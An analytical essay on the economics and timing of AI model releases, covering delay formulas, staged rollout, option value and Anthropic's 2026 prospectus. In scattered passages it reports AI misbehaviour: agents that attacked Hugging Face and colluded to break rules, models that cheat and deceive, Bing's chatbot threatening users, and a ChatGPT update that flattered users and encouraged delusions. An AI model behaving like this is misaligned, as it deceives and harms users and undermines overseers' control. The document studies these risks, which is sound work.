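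The robotaxi industry ended up in that middle ground. Waymo learned on public roads before its cars were perfect, but it began with a small area near Phoenix and expanded slowly. By 2025 its own safety data showed about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Uber and Cruise, which moved faster with less reliable cars, are out of the business.

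### Ground lost to less careful rivals

A developer that waits may lose customers to a competitor that takes fewer precautions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful company's model has a 1% chance of causing a major failure, that three months of extra work would halve that chance, and that risk rises in proportion to use. During those months, half of the company's customers leave for a rival whose model is three times as risky as the original. They add 1.5 percentage points to the rival's risk. The careful company's risk falls to 0.25%, because its model is half as risky and has half as many users. The delay has therefore raised the combined risk from serving these customers from 1% to 1.75%.

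The result changes if the rival is just as careful or if most customers stay. Three months is also a long time in this industry. Bostrom noted in 2026 that it was unclear which developer was ahead, and that any lead was no more than a few months.

The same worry applies to countries. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. That limits how much he is willing to slow down. Chinese officials gave him little reason to expect them to slow down too. Martindale (2026), in *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, reported that they and President Trump had dismissed the American companies' concerns as fearmongering.

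### Lessons from real use

OpenAI has long argued that releasing models gradually to the public is itself a safety measure, and it set out the case in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023. It argued that people and governments need time to understand AI, adapt the economy and write rules, and that they learn more from using a series of slightly better models than from reading about a powerful one that a company keeps to itself. Mistakes also do less harm while the models are weak. On this view, a long pause could make the next step more dangerous, because computers would keep getting cheaper and whoever resumed could make a bigger jump.

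There is good evidence that developers are poor at guessing how people will misuse a model. Before OpenAI offered GPT-3 to customers in 2020, its researchers worried most about political disinformation. In a 2022 review, the company reported that the misuse it actually found included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. More months of internal discussion would probably not have made these the researchers' main concerns.

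OpenAI also wrote, though its critics often leave this out, that the balance of benefits and risks might shift as models grew more capable, and that it would then change its plans for continuous release. Learning from mistakes works only while the mistakes are survivable, and it does nothing about failures that happen before release, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

### The executives who oppose a slowdown

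*Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports why some of the industry's most powerful people disagreed with Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks each company should pace itself until it is confident of releasing something the market will appreciate. He said new laws are unnecessary because "the market forces are already there", and that companies can have both innovation and safety. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that every developer already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and faces "significant liability" if it doesn't. He saw no need for companies to coordinate.

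Both men stand to lose from a slowdown, Huang because Nvidia sells the chips developers use to train models, though that doesn't make them wrong. Customers do punish unreliable products, and a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a good reason to prevent it. But their argument covers only the losses that fall on the company at fault, so it leaves out free riding.

Sam Altman accepts that slowing down has serious drawbacks. He wrote that monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) have "significant costs", but he expects the result to be "well worth" them. So the two sides disagree less about whether waiting has drawbacks than about what its benefits are.

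### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Economists and philosophers have tried to work out when the benefits of advanced AI would justify even a risk of human extinction. The economist Charles Jones of Stanford built two simple models of the choice. In the first model of *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society can switch the AI off at any point and keep its gains. It should leave the AI running as long as

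*v* < *g*/*δ*

where *g* is the growth rate, *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction, and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $40,000 a year each and value a year of life at about $250,000, so *v* is roughly 6. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, *g*/*δ* is 10, and the AI should run until people are rich enough for *v* to reach 10.

How long that takes depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists describe with *γ* (gamma). If *γ* is 1, doubling someone's income adds the same amount to their well-being whether they are rich or poor, and society should run the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. If *γ* is 2, a rich person gains much less from a doubling than a poor person does, and society should stop after four and a half years, with people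 57% richer and a total extinction risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, *g*/*δ* falls to 5, and society should never switch the AI on. Jones chose the 1% and 2% for illustration and calls them "completely made up".

His second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk. When society adopts AI, either everyone dies at once or the benefits last forever. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting when the alternative is ordinary growth of 2% a year.

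| *γ* | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth immediately | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When *γ* is 2 or more, even unlimited wealth justifies little risk, because money can do a person only so much good. But if AI halved the death rate, so that people lived for 200 years on average instead of 100, a risk of more than one in four would be acceptable. People therefore have good reason to be patient if they expect AI mainly to make them richer, but a reason to hurry if they expect it to cure ageing.

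Jones left out the possibility that waiting might make the AI safer, which is what matters most for a developer. He did acknowledge that delaying until the risk stops falling could be best. Tom Houlden (2024) added the option to pause to Jones's model and, after correcting an error in his code in 2025, found that pausing is best in some cases. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would consider the risk of extinction much worse, because extinction also prevents all future generations.

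### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

Nick Bostrom, one of the philosophers who described the unilateralist's curse, centres his analysis on timing. He compares humanity to a patient deciding whether to have a dangerous operation for heart disease that will otherwise be fatal. Superintelligence might kill everyone, but without it everyone alive today will die anyway, most of them within a few decades.

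Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it at once would then lengthen the average life if the chance of extinction *x* satisfies (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. It would be 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives.

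A risk worth taking may still be worth reducing first. In Bostrom's model, safety research lowers the chance of extinction by a fixed percentage each year, while people go on dying of other causes at a rate of 2.5% a year. The best launch date comes when the two balance. Suppose the risk is 20% and research cuts it by a tenth each year. Waiting for the first year lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. Meanwhile 2.5% of people die, and four-fifths of them, or 2% of the population, would have survived a launch. The gain and the loss are almost equal, so the best delay is only about eight months. In symbols, the delay is

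*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the initial risk, *r* is the rate at which research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting doesn't pay.

The table gives the best delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when research cuts the risk by 10% a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

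| Assumption | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| People care 3% less about each later year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after superintelligence is twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| People dislike gambling with their lives | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

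The pace of safety research matters as much as the initial risk. With a 50% risk and research that cuts it by only 1% a year, launching immediately is best under Bostrom's formula, because waiting reduces the risk so little. If research cuts the risk by 90% a year, the best delay is 1.7 years, since most of the danger is gone by then. The best delay is longest when research progresses at a rate between these two.

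Bostrom expects a burst of research progress in the first weeks and months after a system exists, followed by diminishing returns. Until then, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors, but afterward they can study the system itself and use it to speed up their work. He advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the technology quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely.

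The biggest objection is that Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. If future generations matter too, extinction would be incomparably worse than a few decades of ordinary deaths, and even a very long delay could be justified, as he showed in 2003. He deliberately left future generations out of this paper and warned readers not to fixate on his numbers. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström still read the paper as a case for racing ahead, a position Häggström finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

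Bostrom's reasoning also gives people who want AI's benefits soon a reason to fear a backlash. He warns that a short moratorium might become a permanent ban. On his assumptions, 39% of people now alive would die before superintelligence arrived if it were banned for 20 years, compared with 1.2% if it were delayed by six months. Leaving aside the danger from the AI itself, the six months would be worthwhile if they lowered the chance of a 20-year ban by more than about 3 percentage points. Even someone who cared only about getting the benefits soon could therefore want a developer to wait, provided the wait made a ban that much less likely.

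### What developers can do with extra time

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because nobody could say what to do with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and had little ability to deceive or hack. He writes that studying them to learn about the risks of powerful AI was like trying to understand human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

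Amodei thinks the models of 2026 are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. They cheat, deceive and work together against their instructions, so researchers can study these behaviours and test whether a change in training removes them. He believes an extra year or two before models become critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment. This is close to Bostrom's view that extra time is most useful once researchers can study the dangerous system or something like it.

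His verdict on 2023 is too harsh. OpenAI had just spent six months making GPT-4 safer, and governments could have used a pause to set up testing bodies and write rules. His verdict is also convenient for Anthropic, which was trying to catch up with OpenAI in 2023 and had one of the strongest models by 2026. But the central point holds up, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face left researchers a detailed record of how a group of AIs came to break the rules, and no 2023 model could have produced such a record.

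Other people accept that the time is useful but doubt that a year or two is enough. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think it would take many years to become confident that superintelligent AI was aligned, even with AI helping in the research. Much of this disagreement is about the rate of progress in Bostrom's formula. Two years of research would reduce a 20% risk to 5% if the risk halved every year, but only to about 16% if it fell by a tenth every year.

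Short delays attract even more scorn. Anthropic put off its next training run by six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into improving later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Even if AI needs six more generations to reach a dangerous level once it can improve itself, which he considers optimistic, the waiting periods would add up to 12 weeks. His criticism is fair if the danger is a cliff edge that nobody can see, but weaker if it is an ordinary product fault, which two weeks of testing might well find.

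### Does longer testing find the faults?

Waiting sometimes makes a model safer. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, more than 50 outside experts tried to provoke harmful behavior from it. When asked how to kill as many people as possible with one dollar, an early version suggested ways to do it, while the released version refused. By OpenAI's own measure, the released model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to comply with forbidden requests. Users still found ways around the safeguards within days.

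Microsoft put an early version of GPT-4 into its search engine, Bing, five weeks before OpenAI released the model. The chatbot soon declared its love for a *New York Times* columnist and threatened other users, mostly in long conversations, so Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions. More testing would probably have caught this, since a long conversation was enough to trigger it. But Microsoft already had a warning from the previous November, when a user in India complained on a company forum that a trial version of the chatbot was rude.

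In April 2025, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT so eager to please that it praised terrible ideas and encouraged users' delusions. The company withdrew the update within days. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later admitted that this was the wrong decision. OpenAI had no test for flattery, so another month of its existing tests might have made no difference.

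Developers can also wait and find nothing because there is little to find. In 2019 OpenAI thought GPT-2 might be too useful to propagandists, so it released larger and larger versions over nine months while it watched for abuse. It found no strong evidence of abuse and published the full model that November. Bostrom worries that people who conclude that one pause was pointless may refuse a later one that they need.

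The most famous case of a delay that prevented harm comes from medicine. In 1960 a drug company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States, and Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking for more data. While she held up the application, doctors in Germany and Australia noticed that babies whose mothers had taken the drug were being born with severe deformities. Thalidomide harmed thousands of children in other countries and very few in America. The delay worked because the drug's use elsewhere revealed the danger. An AI developer that waits can learn from a competitor's release in the same way, unless every developer is waiting.

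Very rare faults are the hardest to find in advance. RAND researchers calculated in 2016 that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need about 12 years to drive that far. *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017) points out that road tests therefore cannot prove the cars are safe before people start using them.

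The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot. Suppose a fault appears once in 10 million conversations. A test of 100,000 random conversations will miss it 99% of the time, and a test twice as long will miss it 98% of the time. After release, with 100 million conversations a day, the fault will appear about ten times daily. Testers can do much better by deliberately looking for faults, as the experts did with GPT-4, but only if they have some idea what to look for.

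Staged release is often the most efficient way to find such a fault. If the developer first gives the model to 1% of its users, they will have about 30 million conversations in a month. The fault then has a 95% chance of appearing at least once, and it should occur about three times, compared with about 300 in a month of full release. This helps only when the developer can recognise the fault and recover from the first few cases. If the fault is that the model would help someone build a biological weapon, testers need to find it before anyone outside the company can use the model.

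## How should the risk of a shutdown enter a release decision?

A developer deciding whether to test a model for another month has to weigh the danger the extra testing would remove against what would be lost by waiting. A little mathematics makes this comparison precise and shows how much the risk of field-wide restrictions matters.

Suppose that a model released today would have a chance *p* of causing a major failure. Testing finds faults, the developer repairs them, and each month of this work removes the same share of whatever risk remains. After *t* months the chance of a major failure is *p* exp(−*kt*), where *k* measures how quickly the work reduces the risk. If a failure would cost *L* and each month of delay costs *c*, the expected total cost is

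*p* exp(−*kt*) *L* + *ct*

The first part shrinks as the developer waits and the second part grows. The total is lowest when one more day of testing saves exactly what it costs, which happens at

*t* = (1/*k*) ln(*kpL*/*c*)

If *kpL* is less than *c*, waiting costs more than it saves from the first day, and the developer should release at once.

*Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (Awasthi and Chaudhary, 2009) explains that the software researchers Goel and Okumoto proposed this rule around 1980 for deciding when to stop testing an ordinary program. Goel and Okumoto weighed the cost of testing against the extra cost of fixing a fault after release instead of before. Bostrom's formula for launching superintelligence has the same structure but uses deaths instead of money.

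### A worked example

In this invented example, a model has a 2% chance of causing a major failure, which would cost the developer $50 billion in lawsuits, fines and lost customers. Each month of delay costs $1 billion, and *k* is 0.5, so a month of testing removes 39% of the remaining risk. Then *kpL* is 0.5 × 0.02 × $50 billion, or $0.5 billion a month. That is less than the $1 billion a month that waiting costs, so a developer that counts only its own losses releases now.

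Next, the developer allows for a 30% chance that a failure would bring restrictions costing the whole field $2,000 billion, which adds $600 billion to the average loss. Finally, it counts $400 billion of harm to people outside the industry.

| Losses counted | Average loss from a failure | Best delay | Chance of a major failure at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own | $50 billion | None | 2% |
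| Plus restrictions on the field | $650 billion | 3.7 months | 0.31% |
| Plus harm to others | $1,050 billion | 4.7 months | 0.19% |

With all three losses counted, an immediate release has an expected loss of $21 billion. Waiting 4.7 months costs $4.7 billion and reduces the expected loss to $2 billion. Most of that reduction comes early. The first month reduces the expected loss by about $8.3 billion, the fifth by $1.1 billion and the sixth by only $0.7 billion.

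How much of the delay each danger seems to justify depends on the order of the table's rows. Because the table counts restrictions first, the danger to the field seems to justify most of the delay and the danger to people only one extra month. If the developer counts harm to people first, the average loss is $450 billion and the best delay is already 3.0 months, to which the danger to the field adds 1.7 months.

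### What lengthens or shortens the delay

Doubling the stakes adds only 1.4 months to the warranted delay, however high they were to begin with, because each month of testing leaves less risk for the next month to remove. Someone who thinks a shutdown would be twice as bad as others do should therefore not ask for twice the delay. For the same reason, a rough estimate of the loss is often good enough.

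The estimate matters more when a developer is close to releasing immediately. In the example, a developer with a fifth of the business might count its fifth of the loss from restrictions, even if it didn't care about its rivals. Its average loss would rise from $50 billion to $170 billion, and it would wait about a month.

The best delay depends less straightforwardly on how well testing works. If *k* were 0.1, so that a month of testing removed about a tenth of the remaining risk, the best delay would be 7.4 months. If *k* were below about 0.05, it would be zero, because testing would remove too little risk to justify waiting.

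When testing achieves nothing, delay is pointless, but the model may still be too dangerous to release. The formula assumes that the developer will release it eventually. With *k* at zero, the expected loss stays at $21 billion however long the developer waits, so the developer should release the model only if the benefits exceed that loss, and otherwise abandon it.

Improving the tests can be better than prolonging them. If better tests doubled *k* to 1, the best delay would fall to 3.0 months and the expected total cost from $6.7 billion to $4.0 billion. The developer could sensibly spend up to $2.7 billion on the improvement.

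Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studies one way to support such work by moving computing power from customers to safety researchers. In a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's guesses about risk, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any advance in the models' abilities. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service.

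If there is a 50% chance that another company would trigger the restrictions anyway, this developer's caution can prevent only half of the field's expected loss, and the best delay falls from 4.7 months to 4.0. If rivals were certain to trigger them, the best delay would still be 3.0 months because of the other losses.

### Counting each loss once

A developer adding up these losses could count some of them twice. If it would pay $30 billion in compensation to victims, that money appears both in its own $50 billion loss and in the $400 billion of harm to others. Customers who move to a competitor are a loss to the developer but not to the field. Damage to the industry's reputation hurts mostly through lost customers and new rules, so a developer that has already counted those should not count reputation separately. It should also subtract any harm the restrictions would prevent from their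 cost.

A more serious mistake is to count everyone's losses from a failure but only the developer's losses from a delay. Suppose each month of waiting also deprives users of $1 billion in benefits. The total cost of delay is then $2 billion a month, and the best delay falls from 4.7 months to 3.3. But if most customers buy a similar model elsewhere, the cost to society is smaller than the developer's lost sales.

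Keeping a model in-house has dangers too, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. If each month of testing carried a 0.05% chance of an equally costly failure, waiting would cost about $0.5 billion more a month, and the best delay would shorten to 3.9 months. In a related paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan separates the danger of having a model in the world, which accumulates every month, from the danger of advancing to a stronger one. Slower progress adds to the first danger and leaves the second unchanged, unless researchers use the time to make the models safer.

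### Choices that cannot be undone

The formula sets a date in advance, but a developer that waits may learn something that changes its mind. The chance to learn is valuable when the alternative to waiting is a step the developer can't take back. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed this idea for decisions about nature in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A government that preserves a valley this year can still build there next year, but it can't restore the wilderness once it has built.

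An open-weight release raises the same problem. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model has a 90% chance of being harmless and worth $10 billion to the world, and a 10% chance of causing $70 billion of damage. Releasing it now is worth $2 billion on average. If three months of study would reveal which kind of model it is, but reduce the benefit of a harmless one to $9 billion, the developer could wait and release it only if it was harmless. That is worth 0.9 × 9, or $8.1 billion on average, which is $6.1 billion more than releasing it now.

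If the three months taught the developer nothing, a later release would be worth only $1.1 billion, less than releasing at once. The difference between $8.1 billion and $1.1 billion is the value of being able to act on what it learns, which economists call quasi-option value. In symbols, if *B* is the uncertain benefit of a later release, it is

E[max(*B*, 0)] − max(E[*B*], 0)

where E means the average over all the possibilities. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, proves that this can never be negative. He also admits that he, like generations of analysts, had replaced uncertain benefits with their average, which leaves this value out.

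A field-wide shutdown can be hard to undo because engineers leave, suppliers close and voters get used to the ban. A developer that fears a shutdown has a reason to delay a release, because it can still release the model later.

But waiting can close off options too. The OECD's guidance on quasi-option value notes that the costs of a policy may be as irreversible as the damage it prevents. A developer that waits might lose customers or its best researchers for good, and a country that waits might let a rival gain a permanent lead, especially if AI systems are speeding up the development of their successors.

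Neither a shutdown nor a lost lead is always permanent. Italy soon let ChatGPT return, and Anthropic caught up with OpenAI after trailing it in 2023. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, an online essay, treats reversibility as a matter of degree and warns that a delay can mean missing an important opportunity. For a company facing a few months' delay, a decades-long shutdown seems much harder to reverse than a lost lead, but this is less clear for a government worried about China.

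### How fast should society adopt a dangerous technology?

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies similar reasoning to a whole economy. Each industry begins with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some industries that have switched will be unable to go back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely.

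They conclude that society should adopt the technology gradually, beginning with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage, and usually speeding up as people become more confident. An industry should switch once its yearly gain exceeds *μλη* times the lasting cost of being stuck with the new technology after a disaster. Here *μ* is the chance that a disaster lies ahead, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and *η* is the chance that the industry couldn't switch back.

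In the paper's illustration these are 20%, 5% and 50%, so the industry should switch when its yearly gain exceeds 0.5% of that lasting cost. After 20 years without a disaster, *μ* falls to about 8%, which lowers the threshold to about 0.2%.

Faster improvement in a technology can justify adopting it more slowly. In the illustration, if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows 1.8 points faster, adoption should take almost 60. One reason is that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. The other is that when most of the benefits lie far in the future, a short delay loses little of the total. This result holds only if a disaster would destroy more than the technology produces. If the damage would be smaller, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

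In this model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A government could correct this with a different tax for each industry. If it lacked the information to set those taxes, it could let low-risk industries adopt freely and keep the technology out of the most dangerous ones until a set date. A developer could do something similar by releasing an AI system for writing and translation before letting it control power stations.

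The 40- and 60-year figures are a poor guide to how long to hold back a single AI model. They describe adoption by an entire economy, and several of the inputs are little more than guesses. For example, the 20% chance of disaster comes from doubling a survey estimate of existential risk from AI to allow for lesser disasters.

A bigger limitation is that people in the model learn at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Hanemann (1985) noted in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher had made the same assumption about land. That assumption suits a danger that researchers can discover in a laboratory, but not one that shows up only in use. Gan notes that faster adoption is generally better in a later economic model, where people learn by adopting the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that learning from use might justify trying the technology in a few industries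 first.

### When nobody knows the numbers

In practice, the developer would have to guess most of the figures. Not knowing *p* causes the least trouble. If the developer must fix a date in advance, it can use its average estimate of *p*, but it can do better by letting the date depend on what it finds.

Suppose the 2% in the worked example is the average of two equally likely cases: a fairly safe model with a 0.4% chance of causing a major failure and a dangerous one with a 3.6% chance. With all the losses counted, the best delay is 1.5 months for the safer model and 5.9 months for the dangerous one. A developer that knew at the start which model it had would save about $1 billion on average compared with waiting 4.7 months in both cases.

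Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion about superintelligence. In one version of his model, nobody knows the initial risk, and researchers run a new test each time they reduce the risk by a fifth. A more dangerous system is more likely to fail the test. The best plan is then to launch sooner after repeated passes and wait longer after failures. This works only if the people in charge are willing to stop after a bad result.

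Uncertainty about *k* is harder to handle. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much a month of research improves safety, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to promise limits on both danger and delay. In Gan's scenario, a regulator caps the monthly chance of losing control of AI at close to 1%, and no advance may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might otherwise overtake. Without protection, the final model would carry about 57 times the allowed risk. Safety researchers would have to halve the risk almost six times, and each halving would take 2.9 months even with all the company's computing power.

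That comes to about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research were only half as productive as the scenario assumes, the company couldn't keep both promises. If it is as productive as assumed, the company could spend 7.5 months entirely on safety and then follow its original path, and customers would lose only about 4% of the value of its services over five years. Computing power keeps growing during the wait, so the company would need a smaller share of it to make the same progress later and could use the rest for safety or customers.

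If one major failure in 100 cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output, the average loss in the worked example would almost double, to $2,050 billion, but the best delay would rise only from 4.7 months to 6.0. That small increase is reasonable for a loss that money can measure, but not for human extinction, because the answer would depend on an arbitrary price for extinction.

A developer that sets a ceiling on the risk doesn't have to set that price, but the delay becomes much more sensitive to *k*. Reducing the chance of failure from 2% to 0.1% takes 6 months if *k* is 0.5 and 12 months if it is 0.25. Under the cost formula, the same change in *k* lengthens the delay only from 4.7 months to 6.6. A developer that adopts a ceiling therefore has to accept that it may wait a very long time or never release the model.

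The formula also assumes that enough testing would remove almost all of the risk. Suppose instead that half of the original 2% comes from faults that laboratory testing cannot reveal. The best delay then falls to 3.3 months because testing can remove less of the risk, even though the expected loss at release rises from $2 billion to $12.5 billion. More laboratory testing would do little to reduce that loss, but a small release might.

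### Learning from a small release

People can learn about a technology by using it more widely or by letting time pass. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, point out that wider use risks spreading something dangerous that nobody can take back, while waiting postpones the benefits. Some side effects appear only with time, however many people use the product. A staged release lets a developer learn both ways.

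Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend that regulators set a speed limit on how fast a company can scale up a technology, and adjust it as evidence arrives. A company that learns of a danger before the regulator can still go slower than the limit. They prove that such a limit gives society the best worst-case result when the regulator doesn't know what the company will learn or how strongly it wants to expand. Their proof assumes that a technology can never be scaled back once it has spread. That assumption fits an open-weight model much better than one that a company runs on its own servers and can switch off.

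An invented example shows how a small release can reduce risk. Suppose that 4% of models like this one have a dangerous fault, and that half of the faulty ones would cause a major failure if everybody could use them, so the risk is 2%, as before. The developer offers the model to 1% of its customers for a month, and a fault has an 80% chance of causing a minor incident that reveals it. If no incident occurs, the chance of a fault falls from 4% to about 0.8%, and the chance of a major failure falls to 0.4%. A month of laboratory testing in the worked example would have reduced the chance of a major failure only to 1.2%. The developer could then release the model to everyone after about another month and a half of testing. If an incident did occur, the developer would know what to repair.

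The month itself would be fairly safe if the danger were proportional to the number of users, with an expected loss of about $0.2 billion, a hundredth of the $21 billion from releasing the model to everyone. But some dangers, such as help with biological weapons, don't shrink when fewer people have access, and criminals who notice a weakness may keep quiet about it until the full release. Other faults appear only when millions of people, or thousands of AI agents, interact.

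Public reaction isn't proportional to the number of users either. Uber was still testing its self-driving cars when one killed Elaine Herzberg, yet Arizona suspended the programme. If people saw an early incident as a sign of what all advanced models might do, a release to 1% of customers could pose much more than 1% of the danger to the field of a full release. A developer should therefore choose early users and functions that limit how alarming a failure would be, as well as how many people it could hurt.

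The choice of early users matters most for models that are good at hacking. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats a release as a race between attackers exploiting software flaws and defenders repairing them. An attacker has to find a flaw and write a program to exploit it, while a defender has to find the flaw, write and test a repair, distribute it and wait for people to install it. Giving both sides the same model at once doesn't remove the attacker's advantage and can leave the defender worse off. Giving it to defenders first lets them make repairs while attackers still have weaker tools.

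In their calculations, this early access is best for both the defenders and the developer, even after subtracting the losses from delaying the public release. They estimated the models' abilities by asking a panel of language models, so the general pattern is more trustworthy than any exact number of weeks.

Early access helps less if attackers can soon get an equally good model elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that defenders finish in time:

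*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − exp(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

In this formula *μ* is the monthly rate at which defenders complete their repairs, *λ* is the monthly rate at which attackers obtain a substitute, and *τ* is the length of the head start in months. If defenders need two months on average, attackers need six, and the head start lasts three, the defenders have a 65% chance of finishing first. If a competitor's open-weight model cut the attackers' average to one month, that chance would fall to 33%, and doubling the head start would barely improve it. The best delay shrinks towards zero as substitutes arrive faster.

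## How do AI companies weigh these risks now?

AI companies do not publish estimates of how much a field-wide restriction would harm them, or how much that potential harm affects their release dates. Outsiders have to judge from what the companies tell investors, what their safety policies require and which models they have held back. Developers clearly take the danger of a backlash seriously, but they usually give other reasons when they delay a model.

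### Anthropic's warning to investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering. American companies must list the main risks to their business in a prospectus, and one of Anthropic's closely resembles the argument for protecting the field. Anthropic warned that even if its own models did no harm, a serious incident "involving any frontier AI" could cause "broad reputational damage to the AI industry, public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). It also told investors that opposition to data centres could hurt its business, and that its models might improve too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place.

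According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company doubted that anyone could insure it against the worst outcomes, because a catastrophe might be too large for any single insurer and perhaps for all insurers together. If that is right, Trout's proposal to make developers insure against catastrophes would be hard to carry out without government money.

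Anthropic also warned of a backlash against its own calls for caution. Its IPO prospectus said that its positions on AI safety could expose it to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). The company thought it might face investigations, stricter enforcement than its rivals, or worse treatment over government contracts and staff visas. The prospectus does not name President Trump, who had mocked Amodei in September as a "perfect little angel".

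In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. A district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated illegally, but in September a divided appeals court upheld the label, Nolan reported. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

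The argument for slowing down usually leaves out the political risk to a company that calls for caution. The whole field may gain public trust, but that company alone faces the anger of politicians who want AI to move faster. This makes free riding more tempting. Anthropic told investors that it expected to keep speaking out and backing political groups anyway.

### How much a prospectus reveals

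Anthropic's list of risks is unusually long, filling 93 of its prospectus's 335 pages. The list from SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns xAI, fills 38 of more than 250. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's list at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's 2012 offering. But length is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's products are, since the second-longest list, at 50,400 words, belongs to Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

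SpaceX told investors that people might see some of its chatbot's features as exploitative or abusive, which could draw regulators' attention, cause a backlash from users and advertisers, and limit where it can sell the product. Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, have warned for years that flawed or controversial AI products could damage their brands. These warnings all concern harm from a company's own products, while Anthropic's also covers harm from someone else's. The most useful comparison would be with OpenAI, but Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*, does not expect its offering until 2027.

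Investors can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of its prospectus, but they have little reason to sue over a disclosed risk that never happens. Lawyers therefore include almost any plausible risk. The warning about other companies' incidents shows that Anthropic considers such damage possible and important enough to disclose. The warning doesn't give a probability, and a company could include it whether or not the risk had ever delayed one of its models.

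The same prospectus contains warnings about moving too slowly. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about the AI industry, read it in full for *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He found that the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have its models build better models, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. He thought the company was playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety, and he concluded that it would not slow its research unless the whole industry did.

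About a month later, Anthropic announced that it had unilaterally delayed a training run, so the prospectus had been a poor guide to what the company would do, at least in the short term.

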